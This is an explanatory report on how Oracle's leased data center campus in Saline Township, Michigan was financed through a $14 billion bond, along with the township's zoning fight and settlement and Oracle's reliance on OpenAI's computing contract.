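# The $16 billion financing of Oracle's data center in Saline Township, Michigan

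## Who is building the campus, and how a leased data center is paid for

The Barn is a data center campus in Saline Township, a farming community outside Ann Arbor, Michigan. On April 24, 2026, its developer, Related Digital, and the investment firm Blackstone announced financing for the $16 billion project. Oracle, the software and cloud computing company, will lease the campus, fill it with computers and use them to supply computing power to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Related Digital (2026) did not say how much of the total was debt and how much was the owners' money. Lawyers on the deal soon reported that $14 billion came from a single bond issue, and that funds managed by PIMCO, one of the world's largest bond investors, bought the largest share. The deal closed on April 30, according to Gibson Dunn (2026), a law firm that acted for the developer.

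About seven of every eight dollars came from lenders, who depend on one tenant's rent for repayment.

### The companies and what each wants

Related Companies, the long-established New York developer of Hudson Yards in Manhattan, launched Related Digital in March 2025. At the launch, Related Companies (2025) committed at least $500 million, valued its pipeline of projects at $45 billion, and set out to raise up to $8 billion more from investors. Its own commitment was small relative to the pipeline because a developer works mostly with other people's money. It finds land and power, wins the zoning, signs a tenant and builds, in exchange for fees and a share of the ownership. The sites it named that day were in Ontario, Illinois, Missouri and Wyoming, not Michigan. The first one due for delivery, in Ontario, had 64 megawatts of capacity, roughly a sixteenth of what the Saline Township campus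 will have.

Blackstone, which manages more than $1.3 trillion, joined as a co-owner. Bisnow's *Related, Oracle Finalizing $16B Data Center Financing Deal*, citing Bloomberg, reports that it contributed $2 billion. Owners get whatever the campus earns after paying the lenders, so Blackstone is betting that demand for computing will last.

PIMCO wants a fixed payment each year for the clients whose money it invests. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that PIMCO bought about $10 billion of the bonds. PIMCO declined to comment, and its lawyers, Greenberg Traurig (2026), confirmed only that its funds were the biggest buyer. Bank of America designed the debt and led its sale. An arranging bank earns fees for this work and normally aims to pass the debt on to investors.

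Oracle needs data centers to deliver computing it has already sold. In its annual report, Oracle (2026) disclosed $638 billion in signed contracts for work not yet delivered at the end of May 2026, up from $138 billion a year earlier. Pitcock (2025) wrote in *Oracle is Set to Power on New Data Center in Michigan* that Oracle will take over the finished halls, equip them for OpenAI, operate them and pay the whole energy bill. OpenAI counts the campus toward a 4.5-gigawatt agreement with Oracle. In *Expanding Stargate to Michigan* (2025), OpenAI also describes the campus as part of Stargate, the data center program that it announced with Oracle and SoftBank in January 2025. Although OpenAI is prominent in the project's publicity, its role is as Oracle's customer. Related Digital and Blackstone own the campus, and the borrower is a company that those two own.

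The last party is DTE Electric, the local utility. The 'Gander (2025) reported that DTE agreed to supply 1.4 gigawatts, in its first contract with a data center. A utility has large fixed costs for power plants and wires, and a customer of this size can cover much of them if it remains a customer and pays its bills.

### From rent to repayment

Real estate lawyers and bankers have a standard way of putting such parties together, and the Michigan deal follows its outline.

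The financing starts with a project company, which owns a single asset and borrows against it. Here that company is RD Michigan Property Owner I LLC. Paul Hastings (2026), the banks' law firm, identified it as the issuer of the bonds and said it is owned by a joint venture between Related Digital and Blackstone. If the campus fails, the lenders can seize it, but under the usual arrangement they have no claim on Related's apartment towers or Blackstone's other funds. If Related gets into financial trouble elsewhere, its other creditors cannot easily claim the campus.

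Then the tenant signs a lease, well before the building is finished. CommercialSearch's *Related, Blackstone Obtain $16B for Michigan Oracle Project* calls the campus build-to-suit, which means that the developer builds to one tenant's specification under a long lease. Few other companies could use a gigawatt of data center capacity at this site, so the real security for a loan of this size is the lease, not the property. This is why Related Digital's lawyers at Kirkland & Ellis handled the lease and the financing together (*Kirkland Advises Related Digital on Lease and Financing*, 2026). It is also why, according to Bloomberg's account in Bisnow, lenders insisted on changes to the lease so that Oracle would owe its payments even if it left some of the capacity unused.

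Once the lease is signed, the project company borrows most of the cost. It receives no rent during construction, so borrowers commonly set aside part of the loan to cover interest until the tenant starts paying. The rent is then paid out in a fixed order. It goes first to running costs that the tenant does not cover itself, then to the lenders for interest, and then to any principal that is due. The owners receive the rest.

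Losses fall on the owners first, then on the lenders. Suppose the project company had to sell a $16 billion campus while it still owed the full $14 billion. At a price of $15 billion, the lenders would be repaid in full and the owners would keep $1 billion of their $2 billion. At $12 billion, the owners would get nothing and the lenders would be $2 billion short. The owners' money therefore protects the lenders only until the campus has lost an eighth of its value. If the campus were instead worth $18 billion, the owners' stake would double to $4 billion.

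The financing does not seem to cover the computers. Paul Hastings described the bond as paying for the development, construction and ownership of the campus, and Oracle equips the halls after delivery. Oracle told investors in March 2026 that customers in its large AI contracts mostly either pay for the chips in advance or supply their own.

### Why a tenant would rather lease

Oracle has access to the bond market and could have borrowed the $14 billion itself, probably at a lower interest rate. In the year to May 2026, it sold notes due in February 2046 that pay 6.55%. The project company's notes are due in 2045 and pay 7.5%. On $14 billion, that gap comes to about $133 million a year, and a landlord recovers its borrowing costs through the rent. Some of the gap may reflect changes in the market between the two sales, but it is wide enough to need an explanation.

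Oracle's finances largely explain why it is leasing the campus rather than borrowing to build it. The company spent $55.7 billion on capital projects in a year when its operations brought in $32.0 billion, and it ended that year with about $129.5 billion of borrowings. By June 2026 it was the largest borrower outside the financial sector in Bloomberg's index of high-grade US corporate bonds, The Next Web reported. In February Oracle had announced up to $50 billion of new debt and equity and said it expected to sell no bonds beyond that in 2026, which it repeated in June. Borrowing a further $14 billion in its own name in April would have been hard to reconcile with that statement. Under a lease, someone else borrows the money and the developer organizes the construction.

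Leasing also delays when the obligation appears in the accounts, because a lease goes onto the tenant's balance sheet only when it begins. For a campus under construction, that can be years after signing. At the end of May 2026, Oracle had $260 billion of lease commitments that had not yet begun, nearly all for data centers and with terms of 15 to 19 years. That is twice its borrowings, though the comparison is rough because the lease figure includes many years of rent, while the borrowings figure includes only principal.

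In economic terms, the debt remains. Oracle warned its shareholders that if it overestimates demand, or if a key customer cannot pay, it could be "locked into multi-year commitments for excess data center space". It also said its leases typically do not match its customers' contracts in length or price. If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would still owe the rent. The arrangement appeals to bondholders because an established company, rather than OpenAI, owes the rent, but it also leaves them dependent on a single tenant.

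### How to read a bond

A bond is a loan divided into pieces that investors can trade. Suppose a hypothetical bond has a face value, or par, of $100, a coupon of 7.5% and 20 years to run. The coupon is the fixed yearly interest, so the borrower pays $7.50 a year, usually in two equal payments, and returns the $100 at the end.

If investors lose some confidence in the borrower, the bond's price might drop to $90, or 90 cents on the dollar, but the borrower's payments do not change. Someone who buys at $90 collects $7.50 a year, or 8.3% of the purchase price, and gains another $10 when the bond matures. The yield to maturity, which is the annual return to a buyer who holds the bond to the end, is therefore roughly 8.6%. Price and yield always move in opposite directions, and a general rise in interest rates can also push the price down. The SEC's *What Are Corporate Bonds?*, a guide from the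 US securities regulator, gives the example of a ten-year bond with a 4% coupon, which yields 5.31% at $90. An investor who paid $100 loses $10 by selling at $90, but will still get the full $100 by holding the bond to maturity, provided that the borrower can pay it.

The invented bond repays all of its principal on the last day. A borrower can instead repay in installments, which is called amortization. Repaying $5 a year clears the debt in 20 years, and the interest shrinks along with the debt, from $7.50 in the first year to about $7.13 in the second. Few project companies ever have the whole principal in the bank, so they expect to pay off a bond like this one with a new loan. Refinancing risk is the danger that the old debt falls due when lenders want 10% or will not lend at all. A borrower can then default even though its tenant has never missed a payment. The risk is greater with a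 data center, because a lender near the end of the lease has to consider who will want the building next.

Ordinary savers could not buy the Saline Township bonds directly, because the project company issued them in an offering under Rule 144A, which the SEC adopted in 1990. In such an offering, banks buy the bonds from the issuer and resell them to large institutions without registering the resale with the SEC. To qualify, most kinds of buyer must own and invest at least $100 million in securities. CDIAC's *Privately Placed Securities under SEC Rule 144A*, a brief from a California state commission that advises local governments on debt, lists the drawbacks: issuers disclose less, fewer people may buy, and prices are harder to discover. A holder who needs to sell many bonds quickly may have to accept a poor price.

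An investor who wants to keep a bond can, in effect, insure it with a credit default swap. The buyer of the swap pays a yearly fee, say $1.50 for each $100 of debt. If the borrower defaults and its bonds are then worth $40, the seller of the swap pays the buyer the missing $60. Investors can buy a swap without owning the debt, so the fee also serves as a public measure of perceived risk, rising when traders think default is more likely. Holders of the campus's bonds can use swaps on Oracle as a hedge, but an imperfect one, because the bonds can lose value for reasons specific to them even while Oracle keeps paying everyone it owes.

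### The site

The campus will occupy 250 acres of a 575-acre tract of farmland north of Michigan Avenue, in a township of fewer than 3,000 people. The developer, Related Digital, plans three single-story buildings of 550,000 square feet each, according to its project page, *Saline Township*. Together they will have about 38 acres of floor space. The campus takes its name from a historic red barn at the entrance, which the developer is keeping. Related Digital has also promised to preserve more than 750 acres of farmland, wetland and woods. Only 325 acres of the original tract lie outside the development, so much of the preserved land must be elsewhere. Oracle (2026) described it as adjacent to the data center in a release on the construction work.

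Developers measure a data center by the electricity it can draw, because power is harder to get than floor space and the computing that fits in a hall changes with each generation of chips. A gigawatt, or a billion watts, is about the output of one large nuclear reactor or the average use of some 800,000 American homes. Related Digital puts the campus's capacity at more than one gigawatt, while Michigan Public's *Saline residents protest data center project* (2025) and other local reports use the size of its electricity supply, 1.4 gigawatts. The two figures probably measure different things, since a campus needs power for cooling and other equipment as well as for its computers.

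The land had to be rezoned before the campus could be built. The township board voted four to one against rezoning on September 10, 2025, and Related Digital sued two days later (Planet Detroit, 2025).

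## September 2025 to early 2026: the township refuses, is sued and settles

In July 2025, Related Digital applied to move the 575 acres from Saline Township's agricultural zone, A-1, to its industrial and research zone, I-1. It asked for a conditional rezoning, in which it would make a binding commitment to use the land only for a data center. The township's attorney, Fred Lucas, told the local newspaper The Sun Times News that nobody had approached township officials before the proposal appeared on their agenda.

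### The refusal

The planning commission, which advises the township board, took up the request first. On August 12, Related Digital's chief executive, Brent Behrman, answered objections raised at a meeting the week before. The Sun Times News' *Commission votes 5-2 against rezoning 575-acre parcel from agricultural to industrial use* (2025) reports his replies. He said that state highway officials had given the company's traffic study their top grade, that outdoor lights would point downward and dim by half after dark, and that sound on the site would range from 48 to 65 decibels, below the township's limit. He also said property values in New Albany, Ohio, which has several data centers, had risen 14% since 2022, though that is weak evidence without a comparison to similar towns that have none. The commission voted 5–2 to recommend refusing the request.

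Three people who live near the site spoke in favor of the data center. They did not expect the land to stay in farming whatever the township decided, and they preferred a data center to 400 houses or a solar farm. A lawyer for one of the landowners confirmed that the property had left the state's farmland preservation program and that his client would sell. He said two other buyers had shown interest, including the solar developer Invenergy. The residents at the meeting also opposed a solar farm.

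The board voted on September 10, in front of about 100 people. Sheldon, in *Saline Township Board Denies Rezoning Request for Data Center*, counted 24 speakers, 21 of them opposed. They talked about traffic, noise, light, the loss of farmland and the effect on their water. Meerschaert (2025) reported in *Saline Township rejects data center rezoning* that some fought back tears.

Behrman told the meeting that the project would quadruple the township's tax revenue. According to Planet Detroit (2025), the company also offered $3.2 million for emergency services, a community fund and historic cemeteries. Its spokesperson, Natalie Ravitz, said the plan would preserve 70% of the land as open space. Only 57% of the land lies outside the campus, so the 70% presumably includes open ground within it.

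The township's treasurer, Jennifer Zink, moved to refuse the request and read out her reasons. The master plan, which guides the township's zoning, reserved the site for agriculture. The fire department lacked the equipment and training for an emergency at a data center. Vacant land was available in the area planned for industry. Demand for data centers was regional rather than specific to the township. The motion passed 4–1, with the clerk, Kelly Marion, voting against it.

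### The exclusionary zoning suit

Zink later told residents that the developer had promised to walk away if the board voted no, according to The Saline Post's *Embattled Saline Township Board on the Data Center*. Instead, the developer sued on September 12 in Washtenaw County Circuit Court. The lead plaintiff was RD Michigan Property Owner I LLC, the project company that later issued the bonds, and the site's three landowners joined it. They sought an injunction to stop the township from interfering with the data center.

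Exclusionary zoning usually means rules that keep poorer people out of wealthy areas, for instance by blocking cheap housing. Michigan law extends the idea to land uses in general. The *Michigan Zoning Enabling Act* (2006) says a zoning ordinance or decision may not totally prohibit a land use for which there is a "demonstrated need" in the township or the surrounding area, unless the use is unlawful or the township has no appropriate location for it.

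The plaintiffs had strong evidence of a total ban. Saline Township's ordinance had an industrial zone, but according to the complaint it contained no land, and the future land use map set none aside. The developer's lawyers called the zone "mere window dressing", as quoted in Inside Climate News' *Data Center Developer Takes a Small Michigan Farming Community to Court*. They also argued that the location was close to ideal. Several 345-kilovolt transmission lines cross the site, with enough unused capacity for the campus, Planet Detroit reported.

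The board had weakened its own defense on the question of need. Zink's motion treated regional demand as a reason to refuse, but the statute counts demand in the surrounding area. David Landry, a municipal lawyer who represented the township on behalf of its insurer, told residents on September 24 that the surrounding area could reasonably include all of Washtenaw County, according to The Sun Times News (2025). At least two other data center projects were then under consideration in the county.

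The complaint also cited Michigan Supreme Court decisions from the 1970s, one of which held that a total ban on a legitimate use carries "a strong taint of unlawful discrimination". Two further counts alleged that the refusal was arbitrary and that it violated the plaintiffs' right to due process.

The township had a defense, though the case ended before a judge could rule on it. If its master plan did envision industry in an area with vacant land, a court might have found that the township had not excluded industrial uses. Its concerns about the fire department might also have carried some weight. But Landry thought exclusionary zoning was difficult to disprove "unless there's a severe impact on your infrastructure", Planet Detroit reported.

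### Why the board settled

Lucas warned at the September 24 meeting that the plaintiffs might add a claim for damages. He mentioned a northern Michigan township that had recently lost a zoning dispute and owed $50 million, an outcome he called rare but possible. In Saline Township, which has 2,277 residents, a judgment of that size would come to about $22,000 a person. The township's insurance covered zoning cases only up to $500,000, including legal fees. Trustee Tom Hammond said that if the board had fought and lost, it would have had to raise taxes. But the $50 million case was extreme, and the township could have lost the original suit without owing damages, since the plaintiffs mainly wanted permission to build.

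The threatened damages claim belonged to the landowners, not to Related Digital, as Inside Climate News clarified in a correction, and this affected the township's bargaining position. At a later meeting, a resident asked whether the developer would have withdrawn without an agreement by October 14 and, if so, why the board had not let the date pass. Board members replied that Oracle might have left but the landowners would still have gone to court. If the deadline was real, a township with more money might have used it to bargain harder.

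Winning the lawsuit also would not have guaranteed that the land stayed farmland. Lucas expected houses to replace the fields if the data center did not. He also described a worse possibility, in which the private tenant left and the developer found a partner exempt from local zoning, such as a public university. The township would then have a data center, no tax revenue from it and no control over the site. This was speculative, but the University of Michigan was already planning a $1.2 billion computing center in nearby Ypsilanti Township.

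On October 1 the board spent more than two hours in closed session with its lawyers and the planning commission. After the meeting reopened, Landry read out proposed terms for a consent judgment, a settlement that a court enters as its own order. The board approved them 4–1, according to The Saline Post's *Saline Township Board Approves Consent Agreement to Avoid Lawsuit, Awaits Response*. Hammond, Zink and Trustee Dean Marion, who had voted to refuse the rezoning three weeks earlier, voted to settle, as did Kelly Marion. The township supervisor, Jim Marion, cast the only vote against and recalled saying, "If we lose in court, we'll cross that bridge when we come to it."

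Lucas did not want residents to take the vote as support for the project. "This was not a choice between do we want it or not," he said in WEMU's *Saline Township approves consent agreement for rejected data center*. In his view, the board had compared the settlement with what might happen to the township and the land without one. Dean Marion, who has farmed in the township all his life, said "We still hate it" when angry residents confronted the board afterwards.

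### What the judgment requires

Judge Julia Owdziej signed the consent judgment, and the parties filed it on October 15. The developer's financial offer had grown considerably since September.

| Purpose | Offer before the suit | Offer in settlement talks | Final terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire and emergency services | $2 million | $5 million | $8 million |
| Farmland preservation | – | $2 million | $4 million |
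| Community fund | $1 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| Historic cemeteries | $200,000 | Part of community fund | Part of community fund |
| Total | $3.2 million | $9 million | $14 million |

The Saline Area Fire Department gets $7 million of the fire money, and the Clinton and Manchester departments get $500,000 each. Ravitz said taxes would bring the township at least another $1.6 million a year through 2039, and area schools $8 million a year.

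Resident Tim Bruneau thought the township should have asked for far more or refused to settle. He told Planet Detroit that the sum, about 0.2% of the project's reported cost of $7 billion at the time, was "probably a joke" to the developer. Lucas answered that the township could never have raised that much for farmland on its own, and that it would have received none of the protections if it had lost in court.

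The first $2 million for farmland is due only after approval of an Industrial Facilities Exemption Certificate, which reduces the property tax on a project, according to Sheldon's *Saline Township Settles Lawsuit As Data Center Project Moves Forward*. The judgment also required the township to create the special district that this tax break depends on, according to Michigan Advance's *In bid to stop Saline Data Center tax break* (2026).

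Under the other terms, the developer may use the site only for a data center and farming. It may not enlarge the campus, build a solar farm or power plant there, or sell or lease the property to a tax-exempt body, which rules out the university that Lucas feared. Buildings and parking lots must be at least 75 feet from the property line. About 200 acres stay as farmland, wetland and open space, including 47.5 acres of wetland under a conservation easement, a permanent legal limit on development.

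Noise may not exceed 55 decibels at the property line, a level Lucas compared to ordinary conversation. The developer's study had predicted up to 65 decibels on the site, so compliance depends on how much the sound fades before it reaches the property line.

The campus is not allowed to use the kind of evaporative cooling that consumes large amounts of water. Bruneau objected that the alternative would use more electricity, and a University of Michigan report from July 2025 describes the same trade-off. If the campus's water use dries up a neighbor's well or pond, the developer must pay to fix it. Because this covers only losses that the campus causes, any dispute will probably depend on readings from the monitoring wells that the developer must install around the property.

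If the campus stands unused for five years, the developer must restore the land to a natural state. A fund of $5 million to $10 million, subject to review every five years, backs that obligation. The fund equals between $3 and $6 per square foot of the three planned buildings.

Related Digital had offered a few of these protections before the suit, including the limits on cooling and a bond to pay for demolition. The judgment made them easier to enforce, because a court can fine a party that breaks its order.

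### The referendum that never happened

Michigan voters can overturn a rezoning by referendum, but Lucas told residents that they could not use one against a consent judgment. On January 14, 2026, the board voted to rezone the property from A-1 to I-1 "as ordered by the Washtenaw County Circuit Court", according to ClickOnDetroit's *Saline Township residents frustrated after zoning vote blocks referendum*. The vote briefly seemed to make a referendum possible, and opponents set out to force one.

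On January 28 the board voted 5–0 to rescind the industrial zoning. Landry said that a court cannot order a township to zone land in a particular way, and that the new vote made the zoning consistent with the judgment. He also said, as Sheldon reported in *Saline Twp Rescinds Industrial Zoning, Ends Data Center Referendum Path*, that if the data center closed while the land was still zoned industrial, another industrial company could move in, whereas under A-1 the land could return to farming. The vote did not affect the data center, because its permission came from the consent judgment, but it left opponents without a rezoning to challenge in a referendum.

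Related Digital called claims that the board had rezoned the property "100% false". It said the board had only updated a map, since a rezoning would have required public notice and hearings. That is reason to doubt that the January 14 vote was valid, but it does not explain why the board needed a second vote to rescind it.

The reversal may have removed some of the township's legal protection. In October Lucas had hoped that having an industrial site would protect it from more claims of exclusionary zoning. Returning the land to A-1 again left the township with an industrial zone in its ordinance but apparently no land in it, the situation the complaint had attacked. A data center developer would now find it harder to argue that the township excludes data centers, but another kind of industry could still claim that it is excluded. The board asked the planning commission to study where future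 industrial uses might go.

### Kathryn Haushalter's challenge

Kathryn Haushalter, a Marine Corps veteran who served in Afghanistan, lives 256 yards from the site. She and her husband had put their savings into restoring a 200-year-old farmhouse there, according to Husse in *Marine Corp Vet Draws on Service Experience in Legal Fight*. In mid-December 2025 she filed a motion to intervene, asking to join the lawsuit as a defendant alongside the township. She wanted to have the judgment set aside and then fight the developer's claim in court.

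Her main argument relied on Michigan's Open Meetings Act, which requires public bodies to make their decisions in public. The October 1 minutes listed the vote to settle before the motion that reopened the meeting, as if the board had voted behind closed doors. Lucas and Kelly Marion told Planet Detroit (2025) that this was a clerical error. "Everybody saw them vote," Lucas said. A video of the vote in open session supports their account, as does The Saline Post's report from the time.

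Haushalter also argued that the board had never voted in public on the final text or authorized anyone to sign it. The video does not fully resolve this point. On October 1 the board approved terms that its lawyers had outlined, including higher payments that the developer had yet to accept. Third, she argued that the township's ordinance prohibits conditional rezoning, so the township could not grant the same thing through a settlement. Lucas had already said that Michigan case law allows this use of consent judgments.

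Owdziej, the judge who had signed the settlement, denied the motion on February 20, 2026. She ruled that Haushalter had no right to join a closed case and had applied too late. *Lawsuit aimed at stopping Saline Township data center rejected* (Meerschaert, 2026) reported that the judge agreed with the defendants that a 30-day deadline applied. The judge also rejected the charge of secrecy, citing the public comment period and the wording of the motion the board had passed.

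By then a reversal would have been expensive. Alan Greene, the lawyer for the developer and landowners, told the court that investors, lenders and others had relied on the judgment. He said the developers had paid DTE a nonrefundable $40 million deposit and that $2 billion of specialized equipment was on order, Planet Detroit reported. Haushalter's lawyer, Robby Dube, objected that these costs were irrelevant because the hearing was about whether his client could take part in the case. Dube said, according to Sheldon's *Judge Owdzie Denies Civil Suit Brought By Township Resident Kathryn Haushalter*, that Michigan courts had allowed people to intervene as much as ten years after a case began, so a 60-day delay could not be too long.

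Haushalter then asked Owdziej to reconsider. According to Sheldon's *Saline Twp. Resident Appeals Denial Of Her Suit To Intervene*, she argued that the judge had wrongly treated a closed case as a bar to intervention, weighed the merits of the open-meetings claim too early, and applied the wrong deadline. Despite the headline, her motion went to the same court, not a higher one. It is unclear how the judge ruled or whether an appeal followed.

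On January 28, Haushalter and several other residents filed a separate suit seeking a writ of mandamus, an order that compels officials to carry out a legal duty. According to Planet Detroit, they alleged that the zoning board of appeals had failed to hold a required hearing on a permit for temporary structures and fencing. They also alleged that the clerk had refused to publish notice of the January 14 rezoning, a step opponents considered necessary for a referendum. The outcome of this suit is also unclear.

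The consent judgment appears to have survived. When the township considered limiting the project's tax break in the summer of 2026, its attorney warned that one of the limits would violate the judgment and could expose the township to damages, Planet Detroit reported.

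## October 2025: the campus joins the OpenAI and Oracle computing program

On October 30, 2025, fifteen days after the consent judgment was filed, OpenAI, Oracle and Related Digital jointly announced that the Saline Township campus would be part of Stargate. Related Digital (2025) called the campus a multi-billion-dollar investment and expected construction to start in early 2026. OpenAI said in its own announcement that the project would pay for any upgrades to the electricity supply so that local ratepayers would not have to.

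The township had been negotiating over a single tract of farmland while Oracle was looking for sites for the 4.5 gigawatts of computing capacity it had already agreed to supply to OpenAI.

### Michigan's share of Stargate

OpenAI calls Stargate its "overarching AI infrastructure platform", but in practice the name covers a collection of data center projects with different developers and lenders. According to OpenAI, the January 2025 commitment was for $500 billion of investment and 10 gigawatts of capacity. In September, OpenAI (2025) announced five more US sites beyond the first, in Abilene, Texas, and put the total at nearly 7 gigawatts, including projects with CoreWeave, another company that rents out computing power. The Michigan campus raised the total to more than 8 gigawatts and the planned investment to more than $450 billion over three years.

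Three of the six earlier sites are in Texas, and the others are in New Mexico, Wisconsin and Ohio. OpenAI announced much of their capacity as combined totals, so the sites are hard to compare. Abilene was planned at 1.2 gigawatts, and Oracle describes its campus in Shackelford County, Texas, as "gigawatt-scale". If the Saline Township campus counts as one gigawatt, it made up about 12% of Stargate's planned capacity in October 2025 and 22% of the 4.5 gigawatts in the Oracle agreement. At 1.4 gigawatts, the size of its electricity supply, the shares would be about 17% and 31%.

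The program's $450 billion for 8 gigawatts averages about $56 billion a gigawatt. The $16 billion for the Michigan campus, which covers land, buildings, power equipment and cooling, is less than a third of that. Most of the other $40 billion or so is presumably for computers.

A year later, the sites were at very different stages. *甲骨文电话会* (Long Yue, 2026), a Chinese-language account of Oracle's September 2026 earnings call, reports that Oracle had handed over six of the eight buildings at Abilene. OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model there. In a statement on November 20, Oracle said that Abilene was nearly complete and that Shackelford had all its permits. It also said that the handover of racks of Nvidia's newest chips at Shackelford was on track for the coming weeks.

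The New Mexico and Wisconsin sites were less certain. Analysts on the September call asked about delays at both. Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, replied that construction was going well and that neither site affected the company's forecasts for the year to May 2027. But Oracle was still applying for an air permit in New Mexico and working out the power supply with regulators in Wisconsin. Magouyrk also said that Oracle was not relying on a single site. That is a reasonable defense of Oracle, but the other sites benefit someone who holds bonds on a single campus only by helping Oracle keep paying rent.

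### An agreement older than the campus

The first public sign of Oracle's supply agreement with OpenAI came on June 30, 2025, when Oracle told the US securities regulator that it had signed several large cloud contracts. One of them would bring in more than $30 billion a year from fiscal 2028, which begins in June 2027. Oracle did not name the customer, as the newsletter capefearadvisors points out in *Oracle, Adding It Up*. Oracle's annual report a year later still attributed the growth in its contracted business only to "certain significant cloud contracts".

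The press soon identified the customer as OpenAI. *OpenAI Turns to Oracle for Compute*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes OpenAI's plan to buy 4.5 gigawatts of computing capacity from Oracle at locations the companies had not yet announced. It cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI would pay $30 billion a year. Related Digital applied to rezone the Saline Township land that July.

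Later reports gave a larger figure. eWeek's *Oracle Lease Commitments Surge Nearly 150% Amid AI Infrastructure Expansion* describes a five-year, $300 billion contract beginning in 2027. Scott (2026), in *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Moves To Silence Funding Doubts Over $300 Billion OpenAI Computing Deal*, still reported the same size and length in November 2026.

A contract worth $300 billion over five years averages $60 billion a year, twice the $30 billion in the earlier reports. The difference is hard to explain without a published payment schedule. Payments may start lower and rise as more halls open, or the $30 billion figure may have covered only part of what OpenAI eventually ordered.

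### Following the money to the bondholders

OpenAI pays Oracle for computing. Oracle uses that money and its other revenue to buy equipment and electricity and to pay the rent that the bondholders depend on.

If OpenAI pays the same price for each of the 4.5 gigawatts, one gigawatt in Michigan would bring Oracle roughly $67 billion over five years, or $13 billion a year. Interest on $14 billion of bonds at 7.5% is $1.05 billion a year, or about eight cents of each dollar that OpenAI would pay for the campus. The rent has to exceed the interest to repay principal and give the owners a return, but it is still likely to be a small part of Oracle's costs there.

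This makes the bonds look safer than they are. Equipment at $40 billion a gigawatt, spread over five years, would cost another $8 billion a year, and Oracle also has to pay for power and staff. Oracle could give OpenAI a modest price cut and still pay the rent from what the campus earns. But if OpenAI stopped using the campus and no other customer replaced it, Oracle would have to pay the rent from the rest of its business.

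Each of these contracts binds only the parties that signed it. OpenAI owes money to Oracle and has no disclosed obligation to pay the project company. Bondholders who were not paid on time could pursue the project company and its rights under the lease, but they would normally have no claim on OpenAI.

The contracts also last for very different periods:

| Obligation | Who owes it | What is public about its length |
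|---|---|---|
| Computing | OpenAI to Oracle | Reportedly five years from 2027 |
| Campus rent | Oracle to the project company | Oracle's leases that have yet to begin generally run 15 to 19 years |
| Electricity | Oracle to DTE | More than 17 years |
| Bonds | Project company to investors | Due in 2045 |

All four are contracts that a party could try to enforce in court. Stargate's 10 gigawatts and $500 billion, however, are public targets for the program as a whole. The text of the computing contract is not public, so nobody outside the companies can judge how firm it is. It might allow OpenAI to delay a site, move its order to another one, or leave early for a fee.

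If the contract runs for five years from 2027, it ends in 2032, about 13 years before the bonds are due in 2045. Some of the capacity may start later, but five years from any plausible opening date still ends well before the bonds are due. In its annual report, Oracle says that its cloud contracts generally last one to five years and that customers choose whether to renew. It also warns that if customers leave, it may be unable to re-lease or repurpose the space "on acceptable terms, if at all".

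Magouyrk said in September that Oracle had renewed or resold all the graphics chips whose contracts ended that quarter at prices 20% higher than before, although most of the chips were at least four years old. This is good evidence that old equipment can keep its value when computing is scarce, but weaker evidence that it will do so in 2032, when Oracle may have to find a use for several gigawatts of capacity at about the same time, perhaps because its largest customer no longer wants them.

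### How much of Oracle's future revenue is OpenAI's

Companies report contracted revenue they have not yet earned as "remaining performance obligations". If a customer signs up for $10 billion of computing a year for five years, Oracle's remaining performance obligations rise by $50 billion on the day of signing, and its revenue does not change. After a year of service, Oracle has recorded $10 billion of revenue and has $40 billion left to earn. If the customer then goes bankrupt, Oracle may never collect most of that $40 billion.

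At the end of August 2026 the total was $664 billion, up $26 billion in three months, according to Oracle (2026). The company signed more than $30 billion of new AI contracts in that quarter. Oracle's finance chief, Hilary Maxson, told analysts that about half of the total should become revenue within 36 months. That would average about $110 billion a year, compared with total revenue of $67.4 billion in the year to May 2026.

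Oracle does not say how much of the $664 billion OpenAI owes, but the contract appears to have entered the total between June and August 2025. Oracle had $138 billion under contract at the end of May 2025. Three months later it had $455 billion, based on subtracting the $209 billion annual increase reported in the September 2026 release from the $664 billion total. The $317 billion increase is close to the reported size of the OpenAI contract, and it came in the quarter when the press was reporting the deal.

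If OpenAI does owe Oracle $300 billion, that is 45% of what Oracle had under contract in August 2026, down from 66% a year earlier. Oracle's dependence on OpenAI has therefore probably fallen, assuming OpenAI did not also sign some of the newer contracts. Any separate contract for Abilene would also raise OpenAI's share.

Even 45% is a high concentration. An average of $60 billion a year from OpenAI would nearly equal Oracle's total revenue in the year to May 2026, and would be more than three times its $18.1 billion in cloud infrastructure revenue. Oracle acknowledges in its annual report that parts of this business depend on a small number of large customers, and that some customers "may be highly leveraged", or deep in debt.

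### Is a signed contract enough?

Oracle's defense is that it builds for customers who have already signed contracts. The Saline Township campus had a tenant and a user before construction began. Oracle also says that demand for AI computing is growing faster than supply, and it reported that customers were using 97.9% of its graphics chips in the quarter that ended in August.

Customers have also taken on some of the cost by paying for chips in advance or supplying their own, as Oracle said again in June. In September Oracle expected capital spending of $90 billion to $95 billion in the year to May 2027, but no more than $70 billion in net cash outlays. EconoTimes' *Oracle Reports $288 Billion in Future Lease Commitments Amid Cash Flow Gap* (2026) reports that customers prepaid $11.4 billion in the quarter to August. This was about half of the $23 billion that Oracle's operations brought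 in.

Prepayments reduce what Oracle has to borrow, and a customer that has already paid for its chips has a strong reason to keep using them. But they also reduce what Oracle will collect later. It is unclear how much of this applies to OpenAI's original contract, since Oracle has mostly described the arrangement in connection with newer contracts.

Skeptics have focused on what Oracle owes. In December 2025 it disclosed $248 billion of leases that had not yet begun, up from about $100 billion three months earlier. The figure was not in the earnings release and appeared only in the fuller report the next day, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). Jordan Chalfin and Michael Pugh, analysts at the credit research firm CreditSights, called it a "bombshell". The increase came in the quarter in which the companies announced the Michigan campus, though Oracle does not list its leases individually.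 By August 2026 the total had reached $288 billion, EconoTimes reports.

Oracle had $664 billion of revenue under contract, but that revenue must pay for chips and electricity as well as those leases.

The disagreement is mainly about which risk matters more. A contract signed in advance largely removes the risk that nobody will want the capacity when it opens. It does much less to reduce the risk that the customer cannot pay, which matters here because the largest customer loses money.

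### OpenAI's ability to pay

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up nearly 50% from the previous quarter and almost three times the level of a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). But its adjusted losses also widened. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company "remains far off from profitability", as quoted in Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026).

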